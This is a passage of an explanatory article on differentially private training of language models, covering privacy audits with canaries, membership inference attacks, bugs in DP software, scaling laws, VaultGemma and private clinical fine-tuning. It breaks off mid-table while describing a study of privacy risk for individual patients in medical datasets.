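Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning, differential privacy and, for some models, secure aggregation. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty language models that Google had trained this way and released to users. Google first trained the models on public text. Phones then trained them further on what people typed, and Google's server combined the clipped updates and added correlated noise.

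The researchers report the guarantees as ρ, another measure of privacy loss, with values between 0.2 and 2. For Gaussian noise, $\rho = \mu^2/2$, so μ is between about 0.6 and 2. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an attacker could therefore detect at most 5% of the participating devices under the strongest guarantee and at most 37% under the weakest. The stronger guarantees are useful, but the weakest could allow a fairly successful attack.

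By May 2023, all of Gboard's neural networks for predicting the next word had a differential privacy guarantee, and Google had committed to requiring one for future language models in the keyboard. But only two of them also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust Google's server not to examine individual updates before adding noise.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023), published the following month, suggested that protected hardware could be used more in future. With attestation, a phone could check that the server's software adds the noise before anyone sees the total.

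## Testing how much a trained model leaks

Attestation can show which program a server ran, but not whether that program adds the right amount of noise. The hospital can check this with a privacy audit, in which it attacks its own model before releasing it. A model trained without differential privacy has no such guarantee to check, but an audit can still measure how much it leaks.

### Proved limits and measured leaks

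The ε that a privacy accountant reports is an upper bound derived from a proof about the algorithm, and no attack can do better than it allows. A successful attack gives a lower bound, because the true ε must be large enough to permit it. If the hospital's accountant reports ε = 4 and an attack succeeds that would be impossible with ε below 1, the true value lies between 1 and 4. If the successful attack would be impossible with ε below 6, the proof or the software contains an error.

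A failed attack gives a lower bound of zero on the leak, which is true of every algorithm. The model may leak very little, or the attack may have been weak. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and ran the best earlier attack on it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that attack detected 17.5% of the training records, while their own detected 66.3%. Testing the model with only the earlier attack would have badly underestimated the leak.

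### How a canary test works

A canary is an artificial record planted in the training data. The hospital could run a test like this:

1. Write 1,000 fake notes, each containing an unusual detail such as a random locker code.
2. Flip a coin for each note. Add it to the training data if the coin lands heads, and keep it aside as a control if it lands tails.
3. Train the model on the real notes and the planted canaries.
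4. Compute how much training lowered the model's loss on each of the 1,000 canaries, including the controls.
5. Answer "yes, it was in the data" for every canary whose loss fell by more than some threshold.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of planted canaries that get a "yes", and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of controls that do. Coin flips decided which canaries went into the training data, so the two groups differ only by chance, apart from the model having trained on one of them.

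Rearranging the limit that differential privacy places on any membership inference attack gives the lower bound:

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

With a true-positive rate of 49.6%, a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, ε must be at least ln 49.6, or about 3.9. This bound treats the measured rates as exact. With 500 controls, a false-positive rate of 1% means only five false positives, so the true rate could plausibly be 2.3%. Allowing for sampling error in both rates lowers the bound to about 3.0.

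### Canaries that are easier to detect

The figure of 49.6% comes from Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They fine-tuned several models on conversations in which people describe themselves. Each canary was a piece of ordinary text followed by a one-token "secret". Developers had usually picked such secrets at random, but Panda and colleagues looked for tokens that the model would be least likely to predict without training on the canary. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model trained without differential privacy, the results were:

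| How the secret was chosen | Canaries detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| At random (the earlier method) | 4.2% |
| A token the original model considers unlikely | 7.2% |
| A token that is rare in the data | 15.0% |
| A token that rarely follows the one before it | 19.2% |
| A new token added to the vocabulary | 49.6% |

The new tokens worked best because no other record trains the model to produce them. Developers can delete the tokens after the test. With random secrets, the same calculation would have given a lower bound of only about 1.4.

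The researchers then trained models with DP-SGD at a theoretical ε of 4. For GPT-2, new-token canaries gave a measured ε of 0.97 on average (at 95% confidence), while random secrets gave 0.09. The true value could be anywhere from about 1 to 4. The attack used only the finished model's token probabilities, whereas the proof covers an attacker who sees every update during training. The audit also couldn't have confirmed a value of 4, because even getting all 100 guesses right would have shown only ε ≥ 2.99 at 99% confidence. When the model trained on each canary about once instead of about 100 times, with the same guarantee, the measured ε was zero.

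A canary with an invented token doesn't resemble anything a patient or doctor would write. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, instead had a language model write emails at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. The emails were strange but kept some of the usual structure. Some of these canaries leaked from models trained with differential privacy, although every other type of canary tested had shown little leakage.

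Mitchell and colleagues also developed a test for synthetic data. They planted canaries in the Enron emails, fine-tuned a generator on them without differential privacy, and used it to write 100,000 synthetic emails. They then trained a second model on the synthetic emails alone. This model assigned higher probabilities to the planted canaries than to the controls, and it could complete some of them. It leaked much less than the generator, but checking the synthetic emails for copied passages could have missed the leak.

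### Auditing with a single training run

The most direct audit is to train hundreds of models, some with a particular canary and some without, and count how often an attacker can tell them apart. This takes far too much computation for a large language model. Testing many canaries in one model takes less, but the results for different canaries aren't independent, so the usual statistics don't apply.

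The audit in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) trains the model only once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, then ranks the canaries by score after training. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones weren't, and makes no guess about the rest. If δ is zero, each guess is right with a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. The paper proves that the auditor is no more likely to reach a given number of correct guesses than if each guess were independently right with that probability.

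Suppose 90 out of 100 guesses are right. A 90% success rate corresponds to ε = ln 9, or about 2.2, but the auditor might have been lucky. If ε were 1.6, the chance of getting at least 90 right would be about 5%, and it would be lower for any smaller ε. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. Steinke and colleagues tested image classifiers with a proved ε of 4 and found a lower bound on ε of 1.8 when the attacker could see every intermediate version of the model.

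A better attack can narrow this gap. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports lower bounds up to three times as high on the same kind of images. But Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that some of the gap can remain even with the best possible attack. They give three examples of algorithms with an infinite ε that a single run would hardly detect:

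- "Name and Shame" publishes one random record. The auditor learns the result of one coin flip and has to guess the others.
- "All or Nothing" usually publishes nothing, but occasionally publishes the whole dataset. A single run will probably miss this.
- "XOR" takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every other value can work out the last one, but an auditor who has randomised all the values can't.

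The XOR problem also affects DP-SGD, because each update mixes the gradients of many canaries. Training many times with and without a single canary avoids this problem. With enough runs and the best choice of data and attack, the lower bound on ε approaches the true value.

### Audits that exposed faulty software

In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), researchers audited open-source training software with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained models on images of handwritten digits, some with one extra example and some without, and could tell the two groups apart so reliably that ε had to be above 2.79. They were 99.9999999% confident that the software didn't provide the claimed guarantee.

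Doing two steps in the wrong order can cause this kind of failure. DP-SGD should clip each gradient before dividing by the batch size, but *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes software that divided first. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the batch contains 100 notes. Ruth Adler's gradient has a length of 10, so it should be clipped to 1 and contribute 0.01 to the average. If the software divides first, her gradient shrinks to 0.1, which is under the limit, and isn't clipped. Her note then has ten times the influence it should have, while the noise stays the same. A gradient with a length of 100 or more would have 100 times the influence it should.

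*DP-Auditorium* (2023) describes another frequent error, in which some developers save memory by clipping the combined gradient of a group of records instead of each record's own. Changing one record can then reverse the group's gradient, which moves it by up to twice the clipping limit. If the accounting ignores this, the noise is only half as strong as it should be.

Mistakes also turn up in established libraries. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports two bugs in one of the algorithms in Synthcity, a library for generating synthetic data. One of the bugs makes the algorithm add noise of the wrong size. The paper also reports an error in the privacy accounting of SmartNoise SQL, which runs private database queries.

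Audits can miss such bugs, especially when the extra leakage is modest. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), one method failed to flag software that added too little noise, even when the true ε was 2.17 instead of the claimed 1.27. The paper's own audit examines individual training steps, so it would probably miss software that samples its batches incorrectly.

### Same guarantee, different memorisation

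Two models with the same ε and δ can memorise very different amounts, even if neither has a bug. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with DP-SGD using many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They adjusted the noise each time to keep ε and δ the same, and compared only models that performed well.

In one experiment, researchers paraphrased profiles of invented authors to expand the dataset to four times its original size. They trained models on it, then asked each model which genre an author wrote in. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama 2 7B gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others were right for hardly any. The differences grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

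This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which limits how much a model can leak but doesn't predict how much a particular model will. The limit was also very high here. The guarantee covered single records, but paraphrasing had put each fact into at least four, so the ε for a fact was at least 32.

The learning rate shows how settings can matter without affecting ε. It only rescales gradients that already contain noise, so it doesn't enter the privacy calculation. With a learning rate of zero, the model would learn nothing and have the same ε. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, raising the learning rate increased memorisation most, followed by the number of steps and then the batch size. (They shuffled their data but calculated ε for independent sampling, so some of the variation could come from differences in the true ε.)

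Developers usually choose the settings that give the best accuracy for a given ε, but those settings often increase memorisation. Hu and colleagues suggest setting a minimum accuracy and choosing among the models that reach it. If two models processed the same total number of records at the same learning rate, the one with larger batches and fewer steps is likely to have memorised less. A lower learning rate with proportionally more training also tends to reduce memorisation. The hospital would still need to test the model it chooses, because a good result for one model at ε = 8 doesn't show that another model at ε = 4 is safe.

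That test should include real secrets as well as canaries. When Hu and colleagues audited their own models using Panda and colleagues' method, the measured ε had almost no correlation (−0.13) with how much the models had memorised.

### Membership tests that detect the date

Outsiders can't plant canaries in a company's training data, so they have to compare texts that the model probably trained on with texts that it didn't. A popular benchmark, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members.

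However, anyone can tell these groups apart without using the language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, trained a simple classifier that looked only at the words in each article. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack, which did use a language model, identified 43.2%. Das and colleagues beat the published attacks without using a language model on all eight datasets they examined. Wording can differ even between consecutive months. Research papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term linked to a conference deadline that month.

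*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) shows how this can produce a false accusation. A membership test appeared to show that the Pythia models had trained on a set of Wikipedia articles, but their developers had held those articles back. The test had detected that the articles were older than those in the comparison group. The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained on notes from 2024 and used notes from 2025 as controls, since a new drug name could reveal the year. It should instead set aside a random sample of patients as controls before training.

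*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the records used just before a saved version of a model with those used just after it. This comparison is fair for some open models because their developers shuffle the training data, so the two sets of records differ only by chance. In tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of six common attacks did significantly better than guessing.

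### The strongest recent attacks

Hayes and colleagues ran a stronger attack that, unlike those six, uses reference models trained with and without each record. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, and the attack did beat guessing on pretrained models. It was more effective when the target model had trained on the data repeatedly. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC rose from 0.57 after one epoch to 0.80 after ten.

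Detecting a record is much easier than extracting it, so a membership test can't replace an extraction test. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 records that this membership attack rated most likely to be in the model's training data were in it. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken more than 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

Ilić and colleagues' attack on fine-tuned models does not require training reference models. It runs the text through the fine-tuned model and the original public model, and uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model ranks a wrong token first. If the fine-tuned model was trained on the text, the correct token at these positions will usually have become more probable. The attack adds up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probability and divides the total by the sum of the decreases.

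This attack is much less effective if the hospital fine-tunes its model with LoRA instead of training all the parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack detected 82.6% of the news articles in the training data when the researchers trained all of GPT-2's parameters, but only 1.5% when they used LoRA. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 99.0% and 17.6%, so LoRA alone may not give a larger model enough protection.

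An attacker's success also depends on what share of the candidate records were in the training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, and an attack detects 66.3% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. It would flag about 66 members and 99 non-members, so most of the flagged records would be non-members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop in precision for the attack that Hayes and colleagues used, particularly on models trained to avoid overfitting. The records the attack ranked highest were still more likely to be members, which helps an attacker who can check a short list by other means.

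## The cost in accuracy, data and computation

The noise that defeats these attacks also makes a model worse at its task. The drop in performance depends mainly on how much noise remains after averaging over a batch.

### The noise-to-batch ratio

The noise-to-batch ratio is the noise multiplier $\sigma$ divided by the batch size $B$. It measures the noise in each parameter's averaged gradient as a fraction of the clipping limit. For VaultGemma, it is about 1.2 in a million. The hospital can lower its ratio by using larger batches, collecting more notes or accepting a weaker guarantee, but each of these has diminishing returns by itself.

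Suppose the hospital uses all $N$ of its notes in every step. One step has $\mu = 1/\sigma$, so $T$ steps have a total of $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$. Keeping the total at a chosen $\mu$ requires $\sigma = \sqrt{T}/\mu$, and the ratio is then

$$\frac{\sigma}{B} = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\mu N}.$$

Smaller batches never do noticeably better, so this is effectively a lower limit. The table gives approximate ratios for 1,000 steps with $\mu = 1$. Each row takes ten times the computation of the one above it.

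| Batch size | 10,000 notes | 100,000 notes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0007 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

With 10,000 notes, the last tenfold increase in computation has almost no benefit. With batches of 100, ten times as many notes barely help, because the noise multiplier is already below 1 and cannot fall much further. Weakening the guarantee has a similar effect to adding notes, in that doubling $\mu$ roughly halves the noise in the bottom row but reduces it much less in the top row.

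### What the scaling laws predict

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training. To find them for private training, McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They used 18 noise-to-batch ratios, from about one in 8 million to one in 64, and also trained without noise. They fitted a smooth function to the losses. They could then work out the noise-to-batch ratio for any privacy guarantee, number of contributors and amount of computation, and look up the predicted loss without training another model.

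They estimated the computation as

$$\text{operations} = 6 \times M \times B \times S \times T,$$

where $M$ is the number of parameters and $S$ the number of tokens per sequence. That is about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token processed.

With $10^{22}$ operations and data from 100 million people, the best private model has about $10^8$ parameters, compared with about $10^{10}$ without privacy. A larger model would use up computation that private training needs for large batches. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private models usually needed between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, whereas ordinary training works best with about 20.

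The next table gives the lowest loss the study predicts for each combination of ε and number of contributors, even with unlimited computation. Each person contributes one sequence.

| Contributors | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

A loss of 2.26 means the model typically gives the hidden word a probability of about 10%. At a loss of 7.28, the probability is 0.07%, so a hospital with 10,000 notes could not privately train a useful language model from scratch. In the middle of the table, training on data from ten times as many people lowers the loss about as much as increasing ε sixteenfold.

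For 100 million people and ε = 1, the paper's main text gives about $10^{20}$ operations as the point where extra computation stops helping, while a table in its appendix gives $5.2 \times 10^{21}$. The loss levels off gradually, which may explain some of the difference. In both places, the best model has little more than 100 million parameters.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best way to train a private model with a billion parameters would be with data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and $10^{23}$ operations. By their formula, that is enough computation to process about 17 trillion tokens, or each person's 512-token sequence about 33 times. They note that without privacy, two billion examples could train a model with 20 billion parameters.

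Google tested this approach with VaultGemma, using a refined version of the scaling laws to choose the model's settings. According to the *VaultGemma* technical report, the final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the method works beyond BERT. The settings imply about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, which by the 20-token rule would suit an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters.

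The exact figures for other models are less certain. McKenna and colleagues trained with batches of 1,024 and assumed that larger batches with the same noise-to-batch ratio would give similar results. When they checked this, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss than larger ones, and they couldn't explain why.

### Is private training five years behind?

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of about the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, released in 2019. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. ARC-Easy contains school science questions, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

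| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma technical report concludes that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That is fair on average. Google gives scores for VaultGemma and GPT-2 on six benchmarks, and each was ahead on three. But VaultGemma appeared in September 2025, so the gap to GPT-2 is closer to six years. VaultGemma also trained on the same data as the much newer Gemma 2, so private training cancelled most of the benefit of years of better data and methods.

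The gap also depends on the task. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) tested the same three models on writing Wikipedia articles, given the articles' titles. Another language model split each generated article into claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table gives the average share of claims that were correct.

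| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and related topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Random older articles | 22.0% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma's lead over GPT-2 on AI topics means little, because most of those topics didn't exist when GPT-2 was trained. The science result is more worrying. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on Wikipedia science articles created after 2020, even though its training data probably included them and GPT-2's couldn't have.

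At its release, VaultGemma was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. It still seems to be the largest, and Noor and colleagues were still using it as their example of a privately pretrained model in November 2026.

### Why fine-tuning can cost less

The most relevant evidence on private fine-tuning comes from a hospital in Munich. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two sets of the hospital's German records. The model wrote follow-up plans from discharge summaries, scored by their similarity to the doctors' plans, and extracted facts about tumours from pathology reports. They also trained it to sort artificial financial documents into 52 categories.

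Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 124 covered AI topics that were mostly too new to appear in GPT-J's original training data.

| Task | Training records | ε | Before fine-tuning | Private | Ordinary | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up plans | 26,306 | 6 | 0.523 | 0.699 | 0.715 | 92% |
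| Pathology reports | 2,553 | 6 | 0.289 | 0.551 | 0.862 | 46% |
| Financial documents | About 30,000 | 6 | 0.121 | 0.748 | 0.872 | 84% |
| Facts about AI topics | 20,355 articles | 16 | 32.9% | 33.8% | 37.7% | 19% |
| Facts about AI topics | 20,355 articles | 8 | 32.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | None |

The pathology reports fit the pattern of the noise-to-batch ratio, since there were only about a tenth as many of them as discharge summaries. A larger model can make up for some of the lost accuracy. At ε = 6, the private version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.715 on follow-up plans, the same as the non-private 1-billion-parameter model. These guarantees cover single records, so protecting all of a patient's records would probably reduce accuracy further.

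Szep and colleagues describe private training as unstable and sensitive to its settings, though their repeated runs on the discharge summaries gave very similar scores. The bigger concern is that a follow-up plan can score well because it closely resembles the doctor's, yet still name the wrong drug.

GPT-J's results suggest that private fine-tuning teaches a model the form of a text more easily than its facts. The private versions often predicted real science articles better than the ordinary version did, but when they wrote their own articles, fewer of their claims were correct. Human annotators also rated the private model's claims as less accurate in the better articles. A hospital that measures only perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, could miss this loss of accuracy.

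Ramesh and colleagues then tested how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. They trained the small version of GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. With privacy at ε = 30, it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 it learned none of the facts even at that frequency. However, the dataset contained only about 580 sentences per epoch, so the noise was very strong relative to the amount of data. A fact that appears in 60 of a million notes could be easier or harder to learn than in this experiment, depending on the batch size and the number of steps.

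A GPT-2 model trained from random parameters needed even more repetition. A pretrained model already encodes grammar, common facts and much of the reasoning a task requires. Training on the private data only has to adapt it, which takes fewer steps and so adds less total noise.

Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, analyse the effect of one noisy step with a standard inequality. If $r$ is the noise-to-batch ratio, the clipping limit is 1 and $g$ is the averaged gradient before noise, it becomes

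$$\text{expected new loss} \le \text{old loss} - \eta\,\langle \nabla F, g\rangle + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\,d\,r^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nabla F$ is the true gradient, $d$ is the number of trained parameters, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. The second term is the improvement from the gradient, and the last term is the damage from the noise. Training fewer parameters reduces the damage but can also reduce the improvement.

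The inequality assumes that the loss could be equally sensitive to noise in every direction, which seems too pessimistic for pretrained models. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of the RoBERTa model at ε = 5 to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose with size from 57.5% to 71.0% and 77.7%. The larger models received more noise because they had more parameters, but they also started with more useful knowledge.

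How much private data a task needs depends on what the model has already learned. At ε = 1, the largest RoBERTa model learned from 1,024 film reviews to tell positive from negative ones with 93.0% accuracy. Its accuracy was 46.3% when rating reviews on a five-point scale. OPT-350M, another language model, reached 40.8% on the sentence task, where guessing would give about 33%.

### What the comparisons leave out

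Trial runs take computation on top of what is used to train the finished model. To derive the scaling laws for VaultGemma, for example, Google trained each combination of model size and noise level with seven different learning rates.

Developers training a model without differential privacy can save computation by finding a good learning rate on a small model and transferring it to a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that the usual transfer rules fail with differential privacy. Clipping keeps the gradient about the same size in a wider layer, but the noise grows. If a layer has four times as many inputs and outputs, the noise can distort its output about twice as much. The usual rules then lower the learning rate to keep the whole update stable, which also shrinks the useful part of the update.

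They give the small model extra noise so that its balance between gradient and noise matches the large model's. In this example, the small model would get twice as much noise. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2, learning rates transferred this way worked at least as well as individually tuned ones.

Trial runs on the notes also count towards the privacy loss, so papers that report ε for the final run alone understate it. For ten published models with $\mu = 0.5$ each, the total is about 1.6, which raises the maximum share of members that an attacker could detect at a 1% false-positive rate from 3.4% to 23%. Publishing only the best model reveals less, but the hospital needs a separate analysis to prove how much less.

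Tuning on private synthetic data can limit this cost. Sha and colleagues used 0.3 of their total ε to generate such data, then used the data, with no further privacy loss, to decide which layers to train. At a total ε of 5, using anything from 0.1 to 1 for the synthetic data gave between 78.8% and 79.9% accuracy on the sentence task, compared with 77.7% for training every layer. The hospital could also tune on similar public data, which uses none of the privacy budget.

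Most studies compare a private model with an ordinary one trained on the same records. That comparison assumes the hospital could have used those records without protection. If the law or its patients wouldn't allow that, the alternative is a model that has never trained on them. In the Munich study, the model privately fine-tuned on discharge summaries scored 0.699, compared with 0.523 for a model not trained on them and 0.715 for one fine-tuned without privacy protection.

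Better protection might also persuade more people to share their data. In the scaling-law study, the predicted loss is 2.81 with ten million contributors at ε = 4 and 2.82 with one million at ε = 64. If the stricter guarantee attracted ten times as many people, it would not reduce accuracy, although reaching that loss would take slightly more computation.

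## Rare cases and the argument that accurate models must memorise

The accuracy figures for private models are averages, so they can hide much larger losses of accuracy for patients with rare diseases. According to one influential argument, some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model can do well on rare cases only by memorising some of its training records.

### Why the most accurate model might have to memorise

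Suppose the hospital trains a model to refer new patients to one of ten specialist clinics. Only one of its 10,000 notes describes Wilson disease, a rare disorder in which copper builds up in the body. The patient in that note, Patient G, has a tremor and liver damage. These symptoms suggest the neurology clinic and the liver clinic, but the right choice is the metabolic clinic, and the model can learn this only from Patient G's note.

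Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the most accurate model has to memorise records like this one, and many useless records as well. The argument has four premises:

1. Data contain many small subgroups, and the rare ones together make up a substantial share of all cases.
2. Some subgroups appear only once in the training data.
3. A model can't predict reliably for a subgroup until it has trained on an example from it.
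4. A single example doesn't show whether its subgroup is merely rare or a fluke that will almost never recur.

If all four are true, a model will fail on the rare cases that recur unless it learns from one-off examples. If it does learn from them, it will also learn from the flukes, because it can't distinguish them from the cases that will recur.

Feldman measures memorisation of a record by how much training on it raises the chance that the model predicts the record's label correctly, which is similar to counterfactual memorisation. Here the label is the right clinic, so the model has to retain the link between Patient G's symptoms and the metabolic clinic. The argument does not show that the model must also retain Patient G's name.

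The main theorem puts a price on ignoring one-off examples:

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest achievable error} + \tau_1 \times \text{number of one-off examples the model gets wrong}$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected share of future cases that belong to a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in training.

Suppose half of all patients have one of 5,000 rare patterns of symptoms, each of which occurs in one patient in 10,000. The other half have combinations so unusual that each occurs in one patient in 100 million. When the model hasn't seen a pattern, it can only guess the right clinic, and it is right 10% of the time. Among 10,000 notes, about 1,840 of the rare patterns will appear exactly once, as will about 5,000 of the more unusual combinations. A pattern that appears in only one note therefore has a 27% chance of being one that is likely to return, and $\tau_1$ is about 0.27 in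 10,000.

If the model memorises all 6,840 one-off notes, its error rate falls from about 78% to 62%. The whole improvement comes from the 1,840 rare patterns. The other 5,000 patients are exposed to the privacy risk but contribute almost nothing to accuracy.

Feldman also works through a less extreme case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With ten possible labels, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and failing to fit the one-off examples adds about 7 percentage points to the error.

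### Do the premises hold?

The conclusion depends on how common the rare subgroups are. Feldman shows that if the data contain only common subgroups and true flukes, with nothing in between, ignoring one-off examples barely reduces accuracy. If the true frequencies were known, a model wouldn't need to fit the flukes either. The hospital has some of this information, since medical statistics show that Wilson disease will recur.

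Fitting a one-off note is still the best strategy even if a clerk labelled it with the wrong clinic, as long as recorded labels are usually right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well the theory applies to typical datasets.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on real images by training thousands of classifiers on random subsets of the data, then comparing models that had trained on a particular image with models that hadn't. On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images.

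They also looked for pairs of a memorised training image and a test image in which training on the first made the model at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify the second correctly. They found 1,641 pairs in ImageNet and 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. A set of handwritten digits, which vary much less, had 35. When they removed the CIFAR-100 training images in these pairs, accuracy on the matching test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of that loss was on the matching images.

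This is good evidence that some memorised records help with rare cases. The strongest effects were partly an artefact, since they nearly always involved near-duplicates or photographs taken together, but more than 80% of the effects were weaker. Most memorised images had no visible benefit. Of the roughly 18,100 CIFAR-100 images that the models memorised, at most 1,015 clearly helped with a particular test image. Some of the others might have helped with cases that the test set didn't include, and the rest may be the useless examples that the theory predicts.

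A more direct test is to prevent memorisation and see what the model fails to learn. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a training penalty designed to prevent memorisation. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately few images in some classes, a model trained with this penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Accuracy on larger classes improved in only some cases. A penalty strong enough to stop memorisation may also interfere with other learning.

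### How much the model has to retain

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but some problems require a model to retain much more. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its training records, even details irrelevant to the task. In such a problem, the model would have to retain most of Patient G's note to choose the right clinic for the next such patient.

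More data can reduce the need to memorise. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measure how much information a model holds about its training records beyond what it has learned about the general pattern. In one of their problems, the model must recognise a cluster of records, each described by $d$ numbers that follow bell curves. With $n$ examples of the cluster, any accurate model must hold on the order of $d/n$ bits of this excess information. If $d$ is 10,000 and the cluster has one patient's record, that is roughly 10,000 bits. With ten patients, it is roughly 1,000 bits in total, or 100 per patient. In another problem, the requirement falls much faster as $n$ grows, in proportion to $d/2^{2n}$.

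The hospital could therefore reduce the need to memorise Patient G's note by pooling data with hospitals that have treated other people with Wilson disease. But a larger dataset also adds new diseases that appear only once, and according to the theory, the subgroups with the fewest examples contribute most to memorisation.

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove a related tradeoff for a class of simpler training problems. To halve the gap between its error and the lowest possible error, a model must reveal at least about four times as much about its training data. Neural network training isn't in this class, so the exact rate may not apply to it.

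### An audit of individual patients

If accurate models memorise rare cases, patients with unusual records should be easier to identify as part of the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured this risk for each patient in seven clinical datasets.

| Data | Records | Patients | Records per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 224,313 | 64,539 | 3.5 |
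| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 377,110 | 65,379 | 5.8 |
| Skin photographs (Fitzpatrick 17k) | 16,523 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Eye scans (FairVision) | 28,542 | 28,542 | 1 |
| Mammograms (EMBED) | 360,159 | 19,429 | 18.5 |
| Electrocardiograms (PTB-XL) | 21,799 | 18,869 | 1.2 |
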